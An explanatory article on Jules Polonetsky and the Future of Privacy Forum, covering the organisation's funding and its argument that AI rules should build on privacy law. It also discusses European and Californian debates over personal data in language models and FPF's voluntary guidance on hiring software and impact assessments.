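# Jules Polonetsky and the Future of Privacy Forum on AI governance

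## Jules Polonetsky, the Future of Privacy Forum and their path to AI

Jules Polonetsky is an American lawyer and the chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank that works on data and AI policy. Companies provide most of its money. FPF tracks and explains new laws, writes voluntary guidance, and brings companies together with officials, academics and civil society groups. It did this work on privacy for about fifteen years before opening a separate centre for AI in 2024, and it still approaches AI largely as a question about personal data.

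### Career

Polonetsky came to privacy through politics and consumer protection. He practised law briefly in New York, worked as a congressional aide, and represented southern Brooklyn in the New York State Assembly from 1994 to 1997. He was New York City's consumer affairs commissioner from 1998 to 2000. DoubleClick, an online advertising company that Google later bought, then hired him as chief privacy officer. He later held the same post at AOL, and he has led FPF since 2008. He also sat on the founding board of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), according to its profile *Jules Polonetsky, CIPP/US*. He was still FPF's chief executive in June 2026, when he opened the Washington conference described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF’s 2026 DC Privacy Forum* (2026).

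### How FPF works and who pays for it

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) credits Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, with founding the organisation in 2008. Polonetsky, who has run it from the start, also calls himself a founder. The organisation's funding has drawn suspicion since its launch, when the ACLU, a civil liberties group, relayed the charge that companies were paying for an advocacy group to soften the privacy rules they expected.

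The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) counted more than 220 member organisations in 2024. It sells membership at four levels, and each of the two highest includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Fee | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $15,000 (start-ups and non-profits only) | Topic groups, including one on AI, and a monthly call on new developments |
| Advisory Board Member | $35,000 | A seat on the Advisory Board, tracking of US and global legislation, training, a network of senior privacy executives |
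| Chair's Council | $50,000 | Briefings for the member's staff and management, one regional council |
| Guardian | $100,000 or more | Consultation on internal programmes or product reviews, strategic guidance on public policy, all regional councils |

If 220 members each paid $35,000 a year, dues would total $7.7 million. This is only a rough estimate of how much of the budget membership could cover, since some members pay less and some far more. In 2024 FPF took in $9.86 million and spent $14.36 million, according to the tax figures on Grantable's page *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation* (FPF's legal name). Spending also exceeded revenue in the previous two years, and the three deficits total about $10.1 million. American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so a deficit can just mean that an organisation is spending earlier grants.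 Still, FPF's total assets fell from $10.5 million at the end of 2022 to $4.5 million at the end of 2024.

Most of the remaining money comes from grants. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's work on young people and education. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, methods for analysing data while exposing less of it. Senator Ted Cruz attacked FPF's federal grants in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

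Polonetsky has said that over 90 percent of FPF's funding is private. The public tax summaries are not detailed enough to check this. ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* lists contributions as 91.7 percent of revenue for 2023, but that line of the American tax form combines private gifts and membership dues with government grants. Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* lists $12.6 million in federal awards from three agencies, but this is a running total and cannot fairly be compared with a single year's revenue.

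Polonetsky told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI*, that the board of directors keeps paying members from steering the work. He said the board can hire and fire him and includes no donors or corporations. Its members are academics, former chief privacy officers and lawyers. One of them, Alan Raul, who now chairs the board, represents companies, by his own description.

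The Advisory Board is a weaker safeguard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *About FPF* (2022) denies that the organisation is "the policy voice of any group of companies" and cites the input of both boards as a guarantee of its independence. Yet a seat on the Advisory Board is one of the benefits a company receives for $35,000. Academics, civil society figures and data protection officials also sit on the board, and FPF stresses that advisers serve in a personal capacity and need not endorse its positions. These terms do more to separate advisers from FPF's views than to limit their influence on the organisation.

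Polonetsky told Hendrix, "We don't lobby", meaning that FPF does not normally press lawmakers to pass or kill a bill. Its staff ask what a lawmaker is interested in, then explain how Europe or Korea handled the same problem, what people like and dislike about the result, and which academic papers are relevant. They also testify, and he acknowledged that FPF will "have an occasional point of view". The distinction has a basis in tax law, which limits how much a charity may lobby but does not count nonpartisan analysis as lobbying. FPF long had a sister organisation of a type that may lobby freely. That status is not evidence that the group lobbied, and according to the filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Privacy Forum*, it had no assets left at the end of 2024.

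An organization can have views and influence without lobbying. In the same conversation, Polonetsky regretted that the American Privacy Rights Act, a federal privacy bill, had lost its civil rights language, and he hoped that language would return. FPF describes itself as a voice for "technology-optimistic policy". An adviser can also shape a bill without asking for a vote, by choosing which foreign laws and papers a busy legislator sees.

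### Privacy law and automated decisions

Privacy law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. It typically requires organisations to explain what they do with people's data and to keep it secure, and it lets people see, correct or delete that data. Two further principles matter for AI. Purpose limitation ties data to the purpose it was collected for, and data minimisation allows only as much data as that purpose requires.

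Europeans call this body of rules data protection. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *Europe's Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance* that Americans often use "privacy" for the whole problem, while EU law recognises two fundamental rights. One covers private life, the home and communications. The other covers personal data, including information that nobody would call secret, such as a shop's list of customers and their postcodes. The EU's main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. The United States has no general national equivalent, but many states have passed their own laws.

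An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with little or no human judgement, as when a program scores loan applications and the bank refuses everyone below a certain score. If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR permits it only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent, and generally lets the person ask for a human to intervene. It can be hard to tell whether a decision is "solely" automated. A recruiter who interviews only the ten candidates that a program ranked highest does choose whom to hire, but the program has in practice rejected everyone else. American state lawmakers have focused more on how serious a decision's effects are, and their AI bills often use the term "consequential decision" for one that affects access to things such as jobs, credit, housing, education or health care.

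### Three papers with Omer Tene

Polonetsky developed much of his approach to these problems with Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer, when people talked more about "big data" than AI.

*Big Data for All* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2013) starts from a conflict between data analysis and the two principles just described. The most valuable uses of a dataset are often ones nobody foresaw when collecting it. In one of the paper's examples, Stanford researchers mined reports of drug side effects and found that a common antidepressant and a common cholesterol drug, taken together, raised patients' blood sugar. Strict purpose limitation could rule out such work. Tene and Polonetsky want policymakers to weigh the benefits of a use against its privacy risks, and to relax consent and minimisation requirements where the benefits outweigh the risks. In exchange, organisations would disclose the criteria behind their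 decisions and give people their own data in a usable format, so that they could take it to other services and share in its value. Where a company cannot offer access because it no longer knows whose data it holds, Tene and Polonetsky expect its inability to identify people to reduce the privacy concern as well.

Data can hurt people whom it does not identify. A lender that learns from anonymous records that residents of one district default more often can turn away everyone who lives there, and a right to download one's own file does little to prevent this. Polonetsky made much the same point to Hendrix in 2024, when he warned that a company can anonymise its data, still learn something about a population, and use it against them.

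*Beyond IRBs* (2016), also by Tene and Polonetsky, discusses research inside companies. American universities submit studies of people to institutional review boards (IRBs), which can reject a project or require changes on ethical grounds. The federal rules for these boards mainly cover federally funded research, so they usually do not apply to a company that experiments on its own customers. For a week in 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether the emotional tone of posts would spread. When the study appeared in 2014, many people were outraged that nobody had asked the users. Tene and Polonetsky argue for ethical review suited to data research outside universities, in which a body inside or outside the company would examine a project's risks and benefits before it begins.

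Such a body has only as much power as the company gives it. If executives appoint the reviewers, decide which projects they see and can overrule them in private, review can lend respectability to work that would have gone ahead anyway. University boards face pressures of their own, but federal rules require universities to heed them. Polonetsky raised a similar concern in 2024 about the chief AI officers whom companies had begun to appoint, saying that without real power "they can just be for show". The Future of Privacy Forum reprinted the comment in its annual report.

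By 2017 the two had turned to automated decisions. *Taming the Golem*, named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, discusses what a company owes the public when its software produces biased results. Critics had attacked Facebook for letting editors interfere with its list of trending news, and then for failing to interfere with false stories during the 2016 election. Tene and Polonetsky distinguish "policy-neutral" algorithms, which run without active editorial intervention but may reproduce inequalities already in society, from "policy-directed" algorithms, which pursue an aim their designers chose, such as correcting for bias. Amazon, for example, had based its same-day delivery areas on logistics and demand, which left out some poor neighbourhoods, and decided to serve them after public criticism. Tene and Polonetsky accept that companies may make such corrections, but want them to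 tell users when a system follows a policy that users would not expect. They do not ask companies to publish source code.

The neutral category probably doesn't exist. Someone has to choose what a system predicts, and that choice can introduce bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that picked patients for extra care. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software ranked Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Because no designer had set out to pursue a racial policy, a duty to disclose unexpected policies might never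 have applied to the system, and its effects needed to be tested.

### The Center for AI

FPF had worked on AI for seven or eight years when it launched its Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Anne J. Flanagan, the FPF vice president who then headed the Center, told Hendrix that it would bring this scattered work together, put more resources into it and compare how AI was developing across sectors and countries. Its first large project was to help companies carry out impact assessments, which are documented reviews of what an AI system is for, whom it could harm and how to reduce that harm. She said smaller firms had little idea what others in their industry were doing.

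A debate at the launch event took up an old dispute from *Big Data for All*. Tene argued that data minimisation is incompatible with AI, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, opposed him. Most of the audience voted with Tene, though Polonetsky recalled that opinion had moved towards Jain during the debate.

A Leadership Council advises the Center on what to work on. Eighteen of its thirty founding members worked at companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The others included academics, regulators and Connecticut state senator James Maroney. In December 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Center for Artificial Intelligence* page still listed this founding council and named no director.

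The Center now works on newer systems than those Polonetsky and Tene wrote about, but many of the questions are familiar. In October 2026 it began a series of four roundtables on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The first session covered data minimisation. FPF staff have also compared how a federal bill and a California bill define an agent, and have examined the lack of standard tests for how advanced models handle personal data. This focus on privacy fits Polonetsky's view that lawmakers should build AI rules on top of privacy law.

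## The case for building AI rules on privacy law

In his July 2024 interview with Hendrix, Polonetsky said lawmakers should settle the rules on personal data first, then write AI rules for whatever those don't cover.

### The argument

Polonetsky begins by arguing that the problems are old. At DoubleClick, software learned which advertisements people clicked on and adjusted what it showed them, but nobody called it AI. Biased automated decisions and scraping (the bulk copying of information from websites) also came up long before chatbots, and data protection law has dealt with both for years.

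Polonetsky concludes that much AI regulation already exists. He counts foreign privacy laws, the privacy laws of more than a dozen American states, and anti-discrimination laws. He thinks lawmakers should ask where these laws fall short. They might decide, for instance, that scraping was acceptable when it helped people search the web, but should be reconsidered now that AI companies may profit from it and leave the creators of the material with nothing.

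A legislature that wants to regulate scraping for AI first has to know when anyone may collect personal data without consent. If it settles that question only for AI, a data broker and an AI developer could copy the same web page under different rules. "I need the data protection regulation first", Polonetsky said, "and then logically I want to build on it."

He acknowledged that some issues are new. Human extinction "was not on the radar screen" in the days of big data, he said, and now people were discussing it. He said "Okay, so maybe" and returned to the case for building on current law.

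The claim about existing law is stronger than the claim that privacy law must come first. Lawmakers don't have to decide who may scrape the web before they require employers to tell rejected applicants that software screened them. Privacy law has to come first only for questions about collecting and using data, such as scraping, and much of what state AI bills address falls outside those questions.

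Regulators have mostly behaved as Polonetsky's first claim would predict. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, find that regulators apply ordinary privacy principles to AI and recognise "no AI exceptionalism". They also describe how those principles become hard to apply to AI agents, which may decide what data they need, take more than the task requires and act before the user understands what has happened. This is a problem because limits on collection and use work best when somebody can say in advance what a system will collect.

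FPF has tracked the same pattern in Asia. Its 2024 report *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* describes similar concerns but different responses in Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Privacy regulators were among the first officials in the region to act on ChatGPT. In mid-2023, Japan's regulator warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data without consent, and South Korea's fined the company 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting a data leak late. Of the five countries, only China then had binding rules written for generative AI. South Korea has since passed a general AI law, even though its privacy regulator had acted early.

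### Europe's two laws

Polonetsky's main example of the wrong approach is the EU AI Act. The GDPR already had a section on automated decisions, and he had hoped the EU would extend it to AI systems that use personal information. Instead, the EU wrote what he called "a kind of parallel regulation". Flanagan, his colleague at FPF, said in the same interview that the AI Act is based on product liability and presupposes the right to data protection.

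For example, the GDPR and the AI Act both apply when a bank uses software to score loan applicants. The GDPR requires the bank to have a legal ground for using the applicants' data and to assess the risks to them, and it limits refusals made by software alone. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and adds duties on data quality and human oversight, a second assessment that covers fundamental rights, and its own right to an explanation. One or two authorities will enforce the laws, depending on the country. Polonetsky said many data protection regulators saw the AI Act as a threat to their role, and that it would be "a tragedy" if courts needed years to work out how the laws fit together. FPF made the overlap the theme of its 2024 Brussels symposium.

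He cited an FPF study as evidence of how much the GDPR already covered. In *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna examined more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents. To judge whether a human had really taken part in a decision, courts and regulators looked at how the organisation worked, including whether staff had the training and authority to overrule the software. The study also found that the GDPR's general duties of fairness and transparency protected people when the specific rule on automated decisions did not apply. Italy's regulator, for example, had fined food delivery companies over the software that managed their riders.

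The GDPR has needed years of litigation too. The EU's highest court ruled only in December 2023, more than five years after the law took effect, that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Amending the GDPR would have spared Europe a second set of regulators, but it probably would still have led to court cases.

Polonetsky did not discuss another reason for a separate law. The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. In the loan example, that is usually the bank, while the company that built the software may never see an applicant's file. Product law can make that company test its system before selling it. It can also cover AI in machinery, which may involve no personal data.

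The EU is now revising both laws through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The GDPR part is still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Its version would add a provision to the GDPR stating that companies may develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest". This existing ground doesn't require consent, but the company's interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned. Many developers already rely on it for training, though lawyers dispute whether they can.

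The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council refused, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council did accept an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, in building and running AI systems. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) notes that it added safeguards. The European Parliament has yet to take a position. KIberblick expected one in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December 2026 by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks have paused after a split in its largest group.

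Europe may therefore do roughly what Polonetsky recommended in 2024 and put AI provisions into its privacy law. This would mainly make AI training easier. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), considers that a gain because it believes legal uncertainty has held back European developers. The campaign group noyb, in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), sees "massive loopholes for AI". Building AI rules on privacy law does not determine how strict they are.

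Shortly before the Commission made its proposal, FPF published *The Draghi Dilemma*, a guest post warning about such reform. The post gives the views of Kuner, a senior fellow at FPF, rather than FPF's own. Kuner accepts that countries apply the GDPR inconsistently and would support a few targeted changes, but would oppose any that reduce protection or alter the law's basic principles. Kuner also objects that the Commission proposed earlier amendments in May 2025 without consulting anyone.

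### Does a language model contain personal data?

Existing privacy law can be the foundation for AI rules only if it works on the AI systems people use most. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a hard case. Developers train them on huge collections of text. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* notes that researchers have found social security numbers and material from data breaches in such collections. Privacy law plainly applies to what a chatbot writes about people and, with exceptions, to training text that identifies them. Regulators disagree about whether it also applies to the model itself, which is a very large set of numbers.

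The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, a German state regulator, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models hold no personal data. The paper explains that software first cuts text into fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's numbers to capture how likely one token is to follow others. "Mü" is often followed by "ller", but in another context it is followed by "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort. The model does not store the full name as an entry that someone could look up. The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn the model back into its training text.

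However, models sometimes reproduce their training text. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection answers that this normally takes a deliberate attack, which requires so much skill, time and money that it should not count under EU case law on identifying people. That assumption about difficulty was doubtful even in 2024, because in 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, some with personal details. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist who worked on that study, told Bloomberg Tax, in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, that memorisation is real but "not necessarily very, very common", and that whether it matters is a legal or policy question.

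The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took up the question at Ireland's request. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, it concluded that the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from it or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer must show, with tests and records, that the model meets this standard.

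The two European views also differ on models whose developers broke the law when training them. Hamburg holds that the violation does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model. The Board expects that company to check how the developer obtained the data, unless the finished model is anonymous.

California answered with Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The bill provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A staff memo from the state's privacy agency, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), describes the bill as reiterating the existing definition of personal information. According to Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models*, one worry behind the bill was that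 a business could avoid the rules on selling data by compressing personal information into a language model and selling the model.

Suppose that a chatbot gives out a private person's home address, and she asks the company to delete it.

| Position | Does the model contain her data? | What her request reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection | No | The training text, users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, but not the model |
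| European Data Protection Board | Yes, unless the chance of getting personal data out is insignificant | Possibly the model too; if training broke the law, a regulator can order the company to erase the model |
| California's AB 1008 | The AI system can contain it, if it can output the address | Probably the answers: legislative staff suggested that filters, retraining or changes to the model could satisfy the law |

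In its *Letter on AB 1008* (2024), the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) pointed out ambiguities in the bill to Newsom before he signed it and urged California's regulators to work with technologists and foreign counterparts. Three FPF staff, Francis, Do and Gray, later gave a fuller analysis in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* They observe that an earlier draft of the bill referred to "model weights", the numbers inside the model, while the final text refers to "systems", which it does not define. A system includes the filters and interface around a model, so the law may not treat the model itself as containing personal information.

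Francis and colleagues also point out that a company can filter an address out of a chatbot's answers, but must keep some of the person's information to recognise what to block. Removing the address from the model itself would delete it more completely, but methods for making models "unlearn" something were at an early stage when they wrote. If models do contain personal information, they add, a company that buys or licenses one takes on the same duties as the buyer of a large database about people.

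They do not choose between the answers. Their analysis is useful to a company preparing for either outcome, but it gives a legislator little help in deciding which to prefer. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, did choose in February 2026, arguing that language models are not databases and that privacy risks arise mainly when a model produces an answer and someone uses it. That argument supports filtering for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without the filter, and the Board's test deals with that situation better.

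The dispute helps Polonetsky's case because lawmakers who ignored privacy law would still face the same question in any new AI law that gave people rights over their data. But it also hurts his case, because the right to delete data assumes that a company can find and remove a person's record, and a language model has no such record.

### The federal bills

The US Congress has twice come close to the kind of law Polonetsky wants. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 combined general privacy rules with a section on civil rights and algorithms. It would have banned uses of personal data that discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. Large companies whose algorithms posed serious risks would have had to assess those algorithms every year and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but the full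 House never voted on it.

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) followed in April 2024. Its first draft kept similar provisions and let people opt out when a company used an algorithm to make a consequential decision about them. A new draft in June dropped both the civil rights section and the opt-out. The committee then cancelled its vote, and the bill died.

Days later, Polonetsky told Hendrix he was sorry the bill had lost its civil rights language, which did more than any other part to regulate AI. He was still optimistic because successive drafts had begun to resemble one another, and he pointed out that the GDPR had taken seven years. Flanagan named two disputes that Europe had largely avoided, over whether federal law should override state law (preemption) and whether individuals could sue companies themselves.

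Both bills failed, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants privacy law first. States that held off on AI legislation until Congress passed a privacy act would still be waiting. But states can follow Polonetsky's order on their own, as California has done. Its privacy agency used the state's existing privacy act to write rules on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. According to an FPF issue brief, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions about consumers must tell them beforehand, let them opt out and give them information about its use on request.

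### Objections

Privacy laws in most other states are a weaker foundation. They usually exempt government agencies and small firms, and many also exempt banks and health care providers that are subject to federal privacy rules. Outside California, they generally do not protect people as employees or job applicants. An AI law with the same limits would not cover many of the organisations that decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment.

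Polonetsky can reply that he counts discrimination law as part of the foundation, and that other federal laws cover some of the gap. A lender, for instance, must give reasons for refusing credit whatever software it uses. This reply is weaker in medicine. Health privacy rules mainly control who may see or share a patient's records, and would have done little about the cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased. Legislators could also narrow the exemptions, but they would have to overcome opposition from the industries that won them.

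In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt of Stanford University argue that existing privacy laws, including the GDPR, will not do enough to protect people from the data collection that AI encourages. These laws leave individuals to manage their own privacy, one company at a time, although the harms can affect whole groups. King and Meinhardt want companies to collect data only when people opt in, and want rules for the whole supply chain of training data. These remedies are a form of privacy law, so King and Meinhardt could agree with Polonetsky that privacy law should come first. They would disagree with him about how much of it needs rebuilding, and FPF's interest in relaxing consent and data minimisation, which goes back to Polonetsky's papers with Tene, conflicts with their proposals.

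Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, would rather privacy specialists not decide AI policy at all. In a 2023 essay he complained that privacy law was "devouring" other parts of internet law. AI policy also involves free speech, copyright and competition, and expertise in privacy does not qualify anyone to weigh them. The best answer is that AI rules can build on several existing laws at once, with copyright questions left to copyright law. Goldman's point still applies to FPF as an institution, because many of the people it serves are privacy officers, whose responsibilities grow when their employers treat AI as a privacy matter.

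Finally, some AI risks involve no personal data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that FPF has also analysed, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help in making a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Rules on consent or deletion would not address either risk. By December 2026, the debate included proposals to regulate how fast companies develop AI, which Zweifel-Keegan described in *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement*.

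Polonetsky's argument is compatible with such laws, because he asked the EU to build on the GDPR only "where personal information was involved". Read this way, the argument is sound for hiring software, credit scores and training data, but it offers no guidance on SB 53 or the proposals that followed.

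## Guidance for companies, employers and schools

Even where a law applies to AI, companies have practical questions, such as how to test hiring software for bias or what staff may type into a chatbot. FPF tries to answer them in voluntary guidance. Its staff typically review laws, standards and research, consult outside experts and people at companies, and publish a free report. Some reports name corporate partners.

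FPF does not audit companies or certify their products, and nobody else checks whether they follow its AI guidance. Companies are free to ignore the guidance unless they publicly claim to follow it, in which case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a false claim as deception.

### Sorting the harms

*Unfairness by Algorithm* (2017) is FPF's guide to the harms of automated decisions. FPF staff compiled it from books and articles. Gizmodo explained that such harms deserve attention because software that misses signs of child abuse can endanger thousands of children, while a case worker who misses them endangers one. The Future of Privacy Forum (2017) also described these harms to the FTC, which was preparing a workshop on injuries from the misuse of information.

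*Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025), the current version of the guide, sorts harms into four groups and separates harm to individuals from harm to society.

| Group | Harm to an individual | Collective harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of opportunity | A hiring tool rejects a candidate because of birth year | Some groups have less access to jobs |
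| Economic loss | A lender refuses credit to someone because of where they live | Some groups have less access to credit |
| Social detriment | A decision based on wrong data causes distress | People assume that computers are less biased than humans |
| Loss of liberty or life | A risk score affects the length of a prison sentence | Historic police data leads to higher rates of imprisonment for some groups |

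Ezzell added "or life" to the last group and also added a table of risks from generative AI, such as fraud and misinformation. The collective column covers harms that individual remedies often fail to address.

The guide also separates harms that civil rights laws generally forbid, such as charging people of colour more for insurance, from those that are usually legal but seem unfair, such as charging night-shift workers more for car insurance.

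Ezzell lists a hiring filter that favours people who live near the workplace, and so excludes people of colour, as unfair rather than unlawful. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, such a filter can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. If it disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Ezzell warns that the line between unlawful and unfair varies between legal systems, but an employer who took the example as permission to use such a filter could lose a lawsuit.

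### Hiring software

FPF made more specific recommendations in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023), which covers software that helps employers recruit, hire, promote or dismiss people. According to its announcement, FPF released the document with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, which all sell software or services to employers. Workday called the work a "yearlong partnership".

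The practices divide responsibility between developers, which make the software, and deployers, usually the employers that use it. There are four main commitments:

- **Discrimination:** Developers should test for unintended bias by race, gender, disability, age and other traits. Employers should find out how the developer tested the tool and assess any further risk from the way they use it.
- **Notice:** Employers should not use AI secretly for decisions with serious consequences. They should tell applicants how the tool affects the decision, how its developer trained it and what alternatives they have.
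- **Human oversight:** The software should support human judgement, and people should remain accountable for its use.
- **Data use:** Companies should follow data minimisation and respect people's choices about their data. Developers should explain to employers how they use the data they receive from them.

Many of these commitments have qualifiers such as "when applicable" or "to the best of their ability". FPF was more specific about tools that judge candidates by their face, voice or apparent emotions. It urged "extreme caution" and said companies that sell or use them should publish a summary of the evidence that the tools work and are fair.

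FPF left out independent audits because auditors had no agreed technical standards or binding professional rules. This was a reasonable concern, since an audit without a standard can mean very little. But FPF asked less of employers on this point than New York City did, which had begun enforcing a law two months earlier that requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

FPF published a new edition of *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) in August 2026. Dayforce, UKG and Beamery joined LinkedIn and Workday as partners, according to FPF's *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices*. Under the new edition, risk depends on four factors: the data and inferences involved, how much judgement the system exercises, how close its output is to the final decision, and how much the decision matters. A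 chatbot that explains the holiday policy is therefore less risky than one that approves leave. Gray and Rice also recognise that software which screens out most applicants early can determine who is hired, however far it is from the final job offer.

Under the new edition, unexpected inferences about someone's emotions are a sign of higher risk, and developers should base claims about any tool on documented evidence. The edition has no separate rule on publishing evidence for face and emotion tools.

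Gray and Rice recommend bias testing even where no law requires it. This advice matters more now that federal enforcement has weakened under an April 2025 executive order, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, although workers can still sue. Gray and Rice also note that some companies test under attorney-client privilege, which makes them more confident about looking for problems. But privilege can also keep the results from regulators and rejected applicants.

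### Impact assessments

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) draws on FPF's consultations with more than 60 companies about how they assess AI systems. More than 20 member companies attended a workshop in July 2024, and the rest of the material came from interviews and other meetings. The companies spoke anonymously. Companies that agree to discuss AI governance with a think tank probably take it more seriously than most, so the findings may make companies in general look more careful than they are.

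Berrick found that companies usually take four steps, though not always in the same order:

1. They start an assessment, perhaps because a law requires one or because they want to launch a product.
2. They gather information about the system, including its training data, its users and the ways people might misuse it.
3. They weigh the risks against the benefits.
4. They choose measures to reduce the risks, test them and decide whether to go ahead.

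Many companies repeat the process when a system changes or when they use it in a new setting.

The most concrete difficulty was getting information from suppliers. Some suppliers withheld it for commercial reasons, and others didn't know enough about their own training data to answer. Sometimes the buyer could reach only a salesperson who didn't understand the technology. Companies also struggled to foresee every risk and to tell whether they had reduced a risk enough. They often lacked agreed ways to measure this, and a chatbot that behaves well in tests may behave differently with real customers.

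Some problems came from within the companies. Berrick reports that managers who consider a project very risky may face pressure to make it safer instead of advising against it. Many companies also use the assessments to look for risks to themselves, such as leaks of trade secrets. An assessment that finds those risks can still do little for the people whom the system judges.

### Example: a lender's credit-scoring model

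Suppose a lender buys a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The supplier trained it on past loans. The model uses applicants' postcodes but not their race, though people of different races often live in different areas.

The most direct harm is economic loss, when the model rejects someone who would have repaid. If it does this across a district, the whole area loses access to credit, which is a collective harm. A refused mortgage can also keep a family from buying a home, which is a loss of opportunity. If the model rejects someone because another person's debt is in their file, the distress is a social detriment. Loss of liberty or life is unlikely here.

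Ezzell classes it as unlawful to refuse all applicants from particular neighbourhoods, and as unfair not to show some groups certain credit offers. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, named two lending laws that the agency could apply to algorithms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, so it is relevant to refusals based on postcode. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit files, which would help an applicant whose file lists a debt incorrectly.

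When the lender buys the model, it begins an assessment. It then asks what data the supplier used, how the supplier tested for bias and which kinds of borrower the model suits. A bank told Berrick that its regulators expected it to question suppliers. If the supplier will not answer, the lender can test the model on its own past applications or buy a different one.

Next, the lender weighs the benefits, such as faster decisions, against the risks. Suppose the model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants in a test. Dividing 42 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.70. American employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination. A lender can use this rule as a rough warning sign, though it is not a legal test for loans.

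Even this calculation may be difficult, because American lenders generally cannot ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending. Gray and Rice mention a method that estimates race from surname and address when companies lack the data, but its errors would carry over into the ratio.

Finally, the lender removes postcodes from the model and tests it again. Approval of Black applicants rises to 51 percent while the white rate stays at 60, so the ratio is now 0.85. The model passes the rough test, but the lender still doesn't know whether, among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. The lender also has to check whether the model has become worse at predicting repayment.

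Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Berrick found that some companies leave this to the board, and others to the risk managers, the lawyers or several teams together. A careful lender would record its reasons, have staff review refusals and repeat the test after launch. But a lender could also complete every step, record a ratio of 0.70 and use the model anyway, unless the law or its own policy prevented it.

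### Other guidance

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024) advises employers to tell staff to keep personal and confidential information out of prompts unless the tool's terms clearly protect it. This is the current version of a workplace checklist that first appeared in July 2023, for which FPF consulted more than 30 experts.

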